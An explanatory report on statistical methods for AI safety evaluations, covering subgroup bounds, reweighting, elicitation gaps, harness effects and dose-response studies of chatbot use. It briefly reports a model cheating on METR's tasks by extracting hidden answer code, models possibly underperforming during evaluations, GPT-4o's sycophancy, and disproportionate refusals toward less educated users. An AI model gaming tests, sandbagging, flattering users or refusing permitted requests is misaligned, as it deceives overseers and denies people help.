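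The sample needed to detect a difference between subgroups depends on how large the difference is compared with the average effect. If one half of the sample gains 30 points and the other gains 10, the difference and the average are both 20. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, so detecting the difference takes four times as many people, or 600 if 150 are enough to detect the average. If the halves gain 25 and 15, the difference is only half the average, and the trial needs 16 times as many people, or 2,400. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) treats a difference of half the average as a reasonable default, since most treatments that work do so fairly consistently. If one half gains 40 points and the other gains nothing, the average is far from what either half gained, and 150 people are enough to detect the difference.

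A small trial can also overstate a difference between groups when it finds one. Under that default, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting the difference between groups, and the differences that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large. In the Model M trial, a true difference of 11 points would show up as roughly 40 if it reached significance.

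Finding no significant difference between subgroups is therefore weak evidence that a model affects everyone alike. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app at several institutions, found that the app's effects did not vary significantly by demographics or initial mental health after correcting for multiple comparisons. Like the subgroup tests in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, this result does not rule out that some groups gained more than others.

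### Bounding the worst-affected group

The more subgroups an evaluator reports, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses its true value. With ten independent 95% intervals, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten intervals becomes a 99.5% interval, about 43% wider. For significance tests, Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first P value that is above its threshold.

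In safety testing, applying these corrections to a significance test makes it harder to flag a problem, while applying them to an upper bound makes it harder to claim that a model is safe. A developer that corrects its tests but not its bounds has therefore made the choice that favors its model in both cases.

The group with the worst observed result also tends to look worse than it is. If Model M fails 10% of the time in each of ten languages, and the developer runs 100 tests per language, the highest observed failure rate will average about 15%. It would be wrong to publish that figure as the best estimate for the language with the highest observed rate.

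An upper bound for the worst-affected group should be the highest bound across all groups, which may belong to a group with few or no observed failures. Suppose the developer runs 200 tests in each of nine languages and only 20 in a tenth. The highest observed failure rate is 4% (8 failures in 200 tests), with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 7%. The tenth language has no failures, but with only 20 tests its upper bound is about 14%. The upper bound for the worst-affected language is therefore 14%.

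The developer can use the highest of the ten bounds as an upper bound on the worst language's failure rate without a Bonferroni correction. The highest bound can be too low only if the worst language's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer does need the correction to claim that all ten bounds hold at once. The correction would raise the bound to about 9% for the language with 8 failures and 23% for the language with 20 tests.

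### Estimating small groups

A small group's own data may be too noisy to use, while the overall average ignores whatever makes the group different. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

group estimate = w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. A group's estimate stays close to its own rate when the group has plenty of data, and moves most of the way to the overall rate when it has little. Mixed models make this adjustment automatically.

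Suppose 20% of all Model M users complete a task, but 8 of the 20 laboratory technicians among them (40%) do. If true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight w on the technicians' own rate is 0.24, and their pooled estimate is 25%. With 500 technicians and the same 40% rate, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 38%.

Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can hide the one group that is truly exceptional. The technicians' own data give a Wilson interval of 22% to 61%, whereas the pooled 95% credible interval is about 16% to 33%, which excludes the rate they achieved. The narrower interval is right only if technicians are a typical group, and there may be good reason to think they aren't. An evaluator can instead pool them only with similar groups, such as other people with laboratory training. Publishing the unpooled upper bound next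 to the pooled estimate is also safer.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to use data from other groups to improve a group's estimate without pulling it toward their average. Suppose people have graded 50 of Model M's 5,000 conversations with teenagers and found 10% harmful. An AI judge has graded all 5,000 and flagged 12% of those 50 but only 8% of the full set, which suggests that the 50 were worse than usual. The evaluator corrects the human figure by the gap between the judge's two rates, multiplied by a coefficient λ that reflects how closely the judge's grades track human ones. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 10% + 0.8 × (8% − 12%), or 6.8%. Only λ comes from data pooled across groups, so a group with unusually high risk keeps its own high estimate. The correction works less well for a group whose language or slang the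 judge misreads.

### Reweighting to the population of interest

If the sample has the wrong mix of people, an evaluator can combine the group estimates in the right proportions:

population result = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + …

Each θ is a group's estimated result, and each π is that group's share of the target population. Suppose a trial of Model M has 120 students, who gained 10 points, and 30 working adults, who gained 30. The average gain in the sample is 14 points. If the target population is 30% students and 70% working adults, the reweighted gain is 24 points.

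The weighting makes the estimate less precise because the estimate relies heavily on the 30 working adults. Each of them has a weight of 3.5, and each student has a weight of 0.375. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 150 to 59.

Weighting a sample to the wrong population can bias the results. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of AI users, notes that weighting its sample to match all adults would have introduced bias by making it more like people who do not use AI. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so the survey weighted its sample to the estimated make-up of the AI-using population instead. Balancing age and education raised the variance by only about 10%, leaving an effective sample of about 1,800.

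Weights can also separate differences in how well a model answers each group from differences in what the groups ask. If older users get worse answers, it may be because they ask more medical questions. An evaluator can weight the younger users' questions to match the older users' mix of topics, then compare again. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) discusses such weights and warns that they can become extreme when the groups have little in common. One remedy is to compare the groups only where they overlap, but the result then doesn't apply to anyone outside the overlap.

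Test questions may need reweighting too. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites standard questions in the styles of different people. Whether a rewrite succeeds depends on the question's difficulty, so the rewritten set can contain too many easy questions. The paper reweights the results to restore the original mix of difficulty.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. It also assumes that the people tested resemble others in their group, which may not be true when volunteers stand in for attackers.

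Developers that publish results for each group let readers apply their own weights. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) contrasts estimating a result for one chosen mix of groups with guaranteeing bounds for every group at once. Guaranteeing every group's bound usually gives wider intervals, but if all the group bounds hold, so does any weighted average of them. A government could then recalculate the bound for its own population without running a new trial.

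### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early uplift trial that compared two levels of expertise. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students.

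GPT-4's apparently greater benefit to experts in these figures could reflect their expertise, the version of the model they used, or both. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version with its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of expert conversations, and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and about half of them used language models every day, which few of the experts did.

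Chance could also explain the gap, since each combination of group and condition had only about 25 people. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.63-point difference in uplift would have a standard error of 0.8. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, and the study provides little evidence on whether models help experts before novices. A trial that gave both versions of the model to both groups could separate the effect of expertise from that of safeguards, but it would leave even fewer people in each condition.

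The study also shows that correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a safety result is significant. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all 50 would require a P value below 0.001. OpenAI found nothing significant after its correction, but it says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by naming total accuracy as the main outcome in advance.

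### Recent breakdowns by vulnerability, age and language

Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge rated the same answers with and without the client's details, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table gives GPT-5's average scores with 95% intervals.

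| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.08 (5.00 to 5.16) | 5.04 (4.98 to 5.10) |
| Low-vulnerability client | 5.36 (5.15 to 5.57) | 5.76 (5.66 to 5.87) |
| Medium-vulnerability client | 4.54 (4.36 to 4.72) | 4.90 (4.75 to 5.05) |
| High-vulnerability client | 3.03 (2.83 to 3.22) | 3.22 (3.00 to 3.45) |

The other two models showed the same drop of about two points for the most vulnerable clients. The intervals are too narrow if they are meant to cover vulnerable people in general, because each level of vulnerability had only 12 clients per subject, three for each of four themes. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that these clients were not a representative sample. They also did not check the judge against human experts. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, since it was the same in both subjects and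 all three models.

When the researchers added five facts about the client to each health question, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4's two ratings for high-vulnerability clients narrowed only from 2.22 points to 1.44. An evaluation that scores answers without considering who receives them would miss most of this risk, even if its prompts included realistic personal details.

Age can change the model's answer as well as the standard for judging it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child. Compared with giving no clue, hints in the question that the speaker was a child raised scores by 0.887 points on average, and telling the model the child's age raised them by 1.667. Both gains were significant after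 Holm's correction. A developer that tests only with the age stated would therefore overestimate how well its model treats children who don't give their age.

The breakdown by language was less uniform. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin and Hindi, but the drop was largest for some of the smaller models, while several stronger models did at least as well in Urdu as in English. An average across models would therefore not describe either group accurately.

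Results for children are hard to combine because the benchmarks use different age groups. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18. *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* (korabench) uses 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. A 12-year-old is in the middle group of the first and the youngest group of the second, and is too old for the questions written by Arif and colleagues.

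Education and language can combine to affect refusals. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% without a biography. These refusals harm people seeking information. Misuse risk depends on the result under the biography most favourable to the attacker, because an attacker can claim to be anyone.

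### Privacy, stereotypes and information for attackers

Simulated users let evaluators study groups they cannot easily recruit, but the simulations may be caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatured and may exaggerate the results. Evaluators can at least ask people to check the simulations. Arif and colleagues had an AI model play a child in longer conversations, and human reviewers rated 70% of a sample of 100 of its messages as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike. Such a check tests only whether the messages are plausible, as with AILUMINATE's written prompts.

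Studying real users instead requires information about their age, health or education, which many people would rather not give to an AI company. In a small group, even a summary can identify someone. If only one participant is over 60, reporting a result for that age group reveals that person's result. Merging small groups protects privacy, but it may hide which people are most at risk.

Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate their conversations, though they note that donors may not be representative. They also point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They expected the Act to cover services such as ChatGPT if the EU designated them as very large search engines. They propose using census data to broaden their set of invented clients. These clients would represent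 the whole population, so an evaluator would still need to weight the results towards people who use AI for advice.

A detailed breakdown of results on dangerous capabilities can help an attacker. From a table showing that Model M helps virology technicians most, an attacker could learn whom to recruit, or which language to write in if the table shows where the model's safeguards fail most often. OpenAI withheld its tasks and scoring rubrics for a similar reason. It also kept the sample small because every repeat of the trial would expose more people to information about biological threats, but the small sample limited its ability to compare groups.

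A developer could publish the highest upper bound across its groups without naming the group, and give the full breakdown to a government institute or a vetted auditor. The public would still learn how bad the worst case might be. But outsiders could not check whether the groups were sensible, so the developer would need to publish at least the number of groups, the size of the smallest and the date it fixed them. There is less reason for secrecy about harms to users themselves, since parents, doctors and users need to know which groups are at risk.

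## Allowing for what the tested setup missed

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so even a narrow one can exclude the success rate a model could reach with a better setup. Suppose Model M can complete 64% of a set of hacking tasks with suitable software tools, but the testers give it none and it completes 40%. The 95% interval is 31% to 50% with 100 tasks and 39% to 41% with 10,000, and neither includes 64%.

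Weak prompts, too little computing time or an unsuitable answer format can change a score just as much. Capable models may also hold back during evaluations, according to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Small shortfalls in a test setup can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine features of a setup, such as its prompts, tools and reasoning mode, that each let a model show 90% of what it could do. Multiplied together, they would let it show only 39%. In practice the features interact, and a good one can make up for a poor one, so this formula can't be used to correct a real score.

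### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) explains. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored runs with cheating.

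| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A run in which the model cheated is poor evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it could not have, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. The true value probably lies between the results these assumptions give, but the usual interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects only random variation when cheating runs count as failures. Discarding those runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

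The choice also affects the model's ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the 11.3-hour figure. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another team could get different figures from the same tasks.

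### A virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires selecting every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling and hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI had also used an early, slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

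The harder format can also make a difference look larger. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly would get all five right 44% of the time, and one that judges 81% correctly would get all five right 35% of the time. A 4-point gap in single judgements becomes a 9-point gap in scores. Neither format gives the true size of the improvement, so a developer that has both results should publish both.

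Comparisons with people can also mislead when the scores come from different question formats. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote a figure from the test's creators that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The experts were tested on the harder format, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44% on that format, which is twice their score, rather than with its 59% on the easier one.

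### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. It shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task, though it isn't a safety test. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

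The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the effort setting. Readers of academic papers often can't check such settings. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

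OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retains the model's reasoning and condenses its history. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest a similar effect.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did this. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

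ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. For a safety evaluation, the 99.9% would be the relevant figure, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. An upper bound based on the 62.7% would be too low even for what ordinary customers can get from the model.

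### Ways to move towards an upper bound

The obvious remedy is stronger elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the goal as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of work on the model. It cites a team that improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Stronger elicitation takes skilled staff and computing time, usually in the last weeks before a release, and it misses any technique invented later.

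Stopping tests when extra effort no longer raises the score is risky, as Astra's results show. In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort in steps from medium to the maximum added 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. The scores seemed to be levelling off in the low 60s, and nothing in the pattern indicated that a different harness would take Astra to 99.9%.

**Testing without safeguards** prevents refusals from hiding what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a version that refuses no requests. Models are often trained for helpfulness and refusal together, so a developer may have to train this version separately, and then has to protect it from theft. Outside evaluators also need access to such a version, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing safeguards does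 not draw out abilities that need better prompts or tools, and the removal may be incomplete. In a Meta cybersecurity study, models that supposedly ran "without guardrails" still refused some requests. A developer should therefore report how often the unrestricted version refused.

**Fine-tuning for the task** means training the model on examples of the work testers are worried about. It can remove refusals and bring out skills that prompting misses. However, experts have to write the examples, the resulting model is more dangerous, and the method misses skills that the examples do not cover. If the examples are too similar to the test questions, the score may rise without any gain in useful ability. The result is most relevant to the risk from people who could fine-tune the model themselves, who can include ordinary customers. Bowen and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Google's cloud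 service let users fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the training data.

**Expert forecasts** can allow for improvements that do not exist yet. A developer might ask specialists what Model M could score a year after release, with better tools and prompts. To set an upper bound, the specialists should give a score that they think the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding, rather than their best guess. Forecasts take days rather than months, but they can be badly wrong. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many people with AI would finish the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and a forecast of an AI model's score could just as easily be too low. If a developer publishes its forecasts, others can check them later.

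**A safety margin** means acting before a model reaches the level of concern. Shah and colleagues describe margins in months or in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in efficiency. Suppose a developer is worried about models that can do 40-hour tasks, and tests every six months. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the developer should act when a model's time horizon reaches about 14 hours.

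The developer should compare that limit with the top of the interval rather than with the best estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual estimate of 11.3 hours is below 14, but its interval extends to 40. The margin leads to some unnecessary safeguards and delays, and it is still too small if progress comes in a jump. At a doubling every four months, a 20-fold improvement would take more than 17 months, but a single new technique might produce it in a week.

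All five methods also need a test that is hard enough. Once a model completes nearly every task, testers cannot tell how much more it can do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Harder tasks are expensive because people have to complete them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million.

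METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America. A coding score may therefore overstate what a model can do in work that can't be checked automatically.

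### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, and Shah and colleagues admit that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". A cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, allowing for differences in skill. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work, but they leave open how much elicitation is enough.

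Their objection is reasonable for a developer with limited staff. But an upper bound requires the assumption that the testers match the attackers, and a developer that follows the objection can no longer make that assumption.

A developer can include the elicitation effort in its claim. For example, if two engineers spend three weeks and $50,000 of computing time on Model M, the developer can present the result as a bound for people with up to that much skill, time and money. This still requires judgement, since an amateur might download a tool that took someone else a year to build. But outsiders can examine a stated budget, unlike a claim that elicitation was "sufficient". Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that model reports often didn't say what elicitation the testers had used or whether it was enough.

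### One result for each deployment context

The invented table gives four results for Model M, each from the same 100 hacking tasks. The bounds come from Wilson's method and cover only sampling error.

| Safeguards | Tools | Tasks completed | 95% upper bound | People it is most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Yes | 64% | 71% | Someone who has stolen the model or fully bypassed its safeguards |
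| Off | No | 40% | 48% | Someone who has bypassed the safeguards in a simple chat window |
| On | Yes | 6% | 11% | A customer who uses the model as an agent |
| On | No | 3% | 7% | An ordinary user of the chat service |

The four results average 28%, which isn't accurate for anyone. Weighting by use would be worse. If 99.9% of use is with safeguards on, the weighted average would be about 5%, and readers couldn't tell from it that a thief could complete most of the tasks.

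The results are also more useful together. In this test, safeguards reduced the completion rate with tools from 64% to 6%. But Bowen and colleagues point out that testing with safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause, because people keep finding new ways around them. Anyone who finds a complete bypass moves from the third row of the table to the first. The 71% is therefore a better guide than the 11% to the most a determined customer could do, and only if the elicitation was good enough.

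The combination can also help developers decide how to release a model. According to Bowen and colleagues, a dangerous model that reliably refuses harmful requests may be suitable for restricted access through the developer's own servers, but the developer should not release its weights. A model that has no dangerous abilities but often complies with dangerous requests may be safe to deploy, though the developer needs to improve its safeguards before a more capable model arrives. A score from only one version of either model would not measure both its abilities and how reliably it refuses.

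Every figure in a comparison needs a label describing its setup. When OpenAI announced Astra's "0% of cases", it specified in the same sentence that GPT-5.6 Sol had run without production safeguards, but gave no setting for Astra. Labels also need to cover tools, reasoning effort and harness. A table of every combination would soon become unreadable, so a developer can limit it to the contexts it offers, plus the one with the most capable setup and no safeguards. That last context was hard to judge from past reports. Reed and colleagues audited three and found full details of elicitation in none of them.

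### Stating a judgement as a range

The developer still has to judge how much the tests missed. Wilson and colleagues recommend a practice from risk science, in which assessors give a range of probabilities and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. For example, an assessor might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. The assessor then thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and no more likely than getting heads in one.

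The range reflects a lack of knowledge, which further research can reduce, rather than randomness in the results. The strength label adds separate information, since two assessors might both give 25% to 50%, one after a year of experiments and the other after an afternoon's discussion. A weak label doesn't mean the assessor did poor work, because even careful people may have very little data.

Suppose Model M's developer judges that there is a 10% to 30% chance that a determined user could exceed the 71% bound with methods its testers did not try. Sampling error adds up to 5 points, if the developer treats the 5% allowance as a probability, as a Bayesian bound permits. The chance that the true figure is above 71% could then be as high as 15% to 35%. The developer should therefore claim only about 65% to 85% confidence in the bound, even though the formula gave 95%. It might write:

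> We are 65% to 85% confident that people with up to $50,000 and three weeks could not get Model M to complete more than 71% of these tasks. The evidence is weak because only one team tried, and it did not fine-tune the model.

METR used a similar approach when it reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. By Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Its range is wider than the 95% interval because METR also considered problems the interval left out. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

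In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Readers can't check much of the other evidence, since Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

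## Relating the amount of AI use to harm

Even a perfect bound on Model M's behaviour is not enough to estimate how many people the model harms. If 1% of its answers to distressed users were unsafe, the developer would still not know whether ten such answers do ten times the damage of one, or whether most people come to no harm until they have talked to the model every night for months. Answering these questions requires a dose-response relationship, the second step of the Red Book's risk assessment. For misuse, the dose would be the help an attacker gets, but for harm to users it is their own contact with the model, and researchers have only begun to measure its effects.

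The table of terms gave an invented example of a curve relating daily companionship chat to dependence. To measure such a curve, researchers need a unit of dose, such as minutes a day over six months, and an outcome measured the same way for everyone, such as a score above a fixed cut-off on a questionnaire. They also need to specify the population, since 13-year-olds might have a steeper curve than 40-year-olds, and include a comparison group to show how many people would have developed the same problem with less chat or none.

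Finding a fair comparison group is usually the hardest part because people choose how much they chat. Suppose lonely people have an 8% chance of becoming depressed within a year and everyone else has a 1% chance, however much they use Model M. If 10% of light users and 60% of heavy users are lonely, 1.7% of light users and 5.2% of heavy users will become depressed. The heavy users' rate is about three times as high, even though using the model has no effect on depression in this example.

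### What counts as a dose of AI

Sixty hours of chat could mean two hours a day for a month or twelve hours a day for five days, and these would probably have different effects. An hour spent fixing a spreadsheet is also a different exposure from an hour spent talking about a divorce. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, propose recording each person's access to AI, the tools they use, the intensity of their use (its frequency, duration and trend), its purpose, and how dependent on it they are. But dependence is also one of the harms, so a study that included it in the measure of exposure would partly be relating the harm to itself.

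A person's purpose in using AI can change without them deciding to change it. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei on "relational drift", in which people start using a chatbot for work or errands and gradually begin asking it for advice about their lives. A survey that records purpose only once would miss this change.

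Researchers often have to ask people how much they use AI, and Parikh and colleagues warn that people misjudge their digital habits. Random errors in people's answers flatten the estimated relationship between use and harm, which can make a model look safer than it is. If the errors vary as much as true use does, a fitted straight line is half as steep as it should be.

The product also changes. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. That month it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats, as Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. An hour of ChatGPT use in May was therefore a different exposure from an hour in March. A drug trial would have the same problem if the manufacturer changed the ingredients halfway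 through.

Because chatbots can personalise their responses, two people who spend the same time with the same chatbot may receive quite different treatment. Parikh and colleagues point out that this breaks a standard assumption of causal studies, that everyone at a given dose receives the same treatment. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of an hour with a chatbot that adapts to its users, but the estimate may not apply to a chatbot that adapts differently.

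### People who never open a chatbot

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the concentration of pollutants in the shared air and personal exposure is what each person breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure happens without a person choosing it, such as when an algorithm ranks their news feed, assesses their insurance claim or sets their priority in an emergency department.

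The right comparison group depends on whether the harm comes from using AI or from being exposed to its output. People who don't use chatbots are a reasonable comparison group in a study of emotional dependence on chatbots, provided they are otherwise similar to users, but a poor one in a study of AI-written health misinformation, which they may also read. Their exposure would tend to make the measured effect too small, as contamination does in an uplift trial. One person's use can also change what an algorithm shows their friends, so randomly assigning individuals does not fully separate the groups.

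Parikh and colleagues illustrate personal exposure with a survey of 1,163 US adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 57% of respondents used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, as did 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Black adults were the most likely to use AI tools for health, at 30% compared with 17% overall, though the figures for racial groups come from small samples.

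These figures describe who uses AI and how much, but the survey did not link AI use to health. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey does. Companies' logs are far more detailed, but they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

### A trial with five intensities

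*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a dose-response curve for a chatbot. The dose was the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, claims of emotions and experiences, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. The researchers controlled it with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity. They used the vector to create five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (intensely relationship-seeking).

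Steering kept the dose of relationship-seeking stable. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The score moved by about four points for models given only written instructions, so users of those models in a trial could have changed their own dose by asking.

The two trials together had 3,534 participants, all UK adults. In the month-long trial, 2,028 people talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each intensity. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

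Attachment rose with intensity up to +0.5 and was lower at +1. The main measure of attachment was how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two cold ones.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
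| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

People also found the moderate version the most appealing, though the appeal faded. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, sadness at parting grew in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of that growth came in the last week, so it may be partly because participants were about to lose access.

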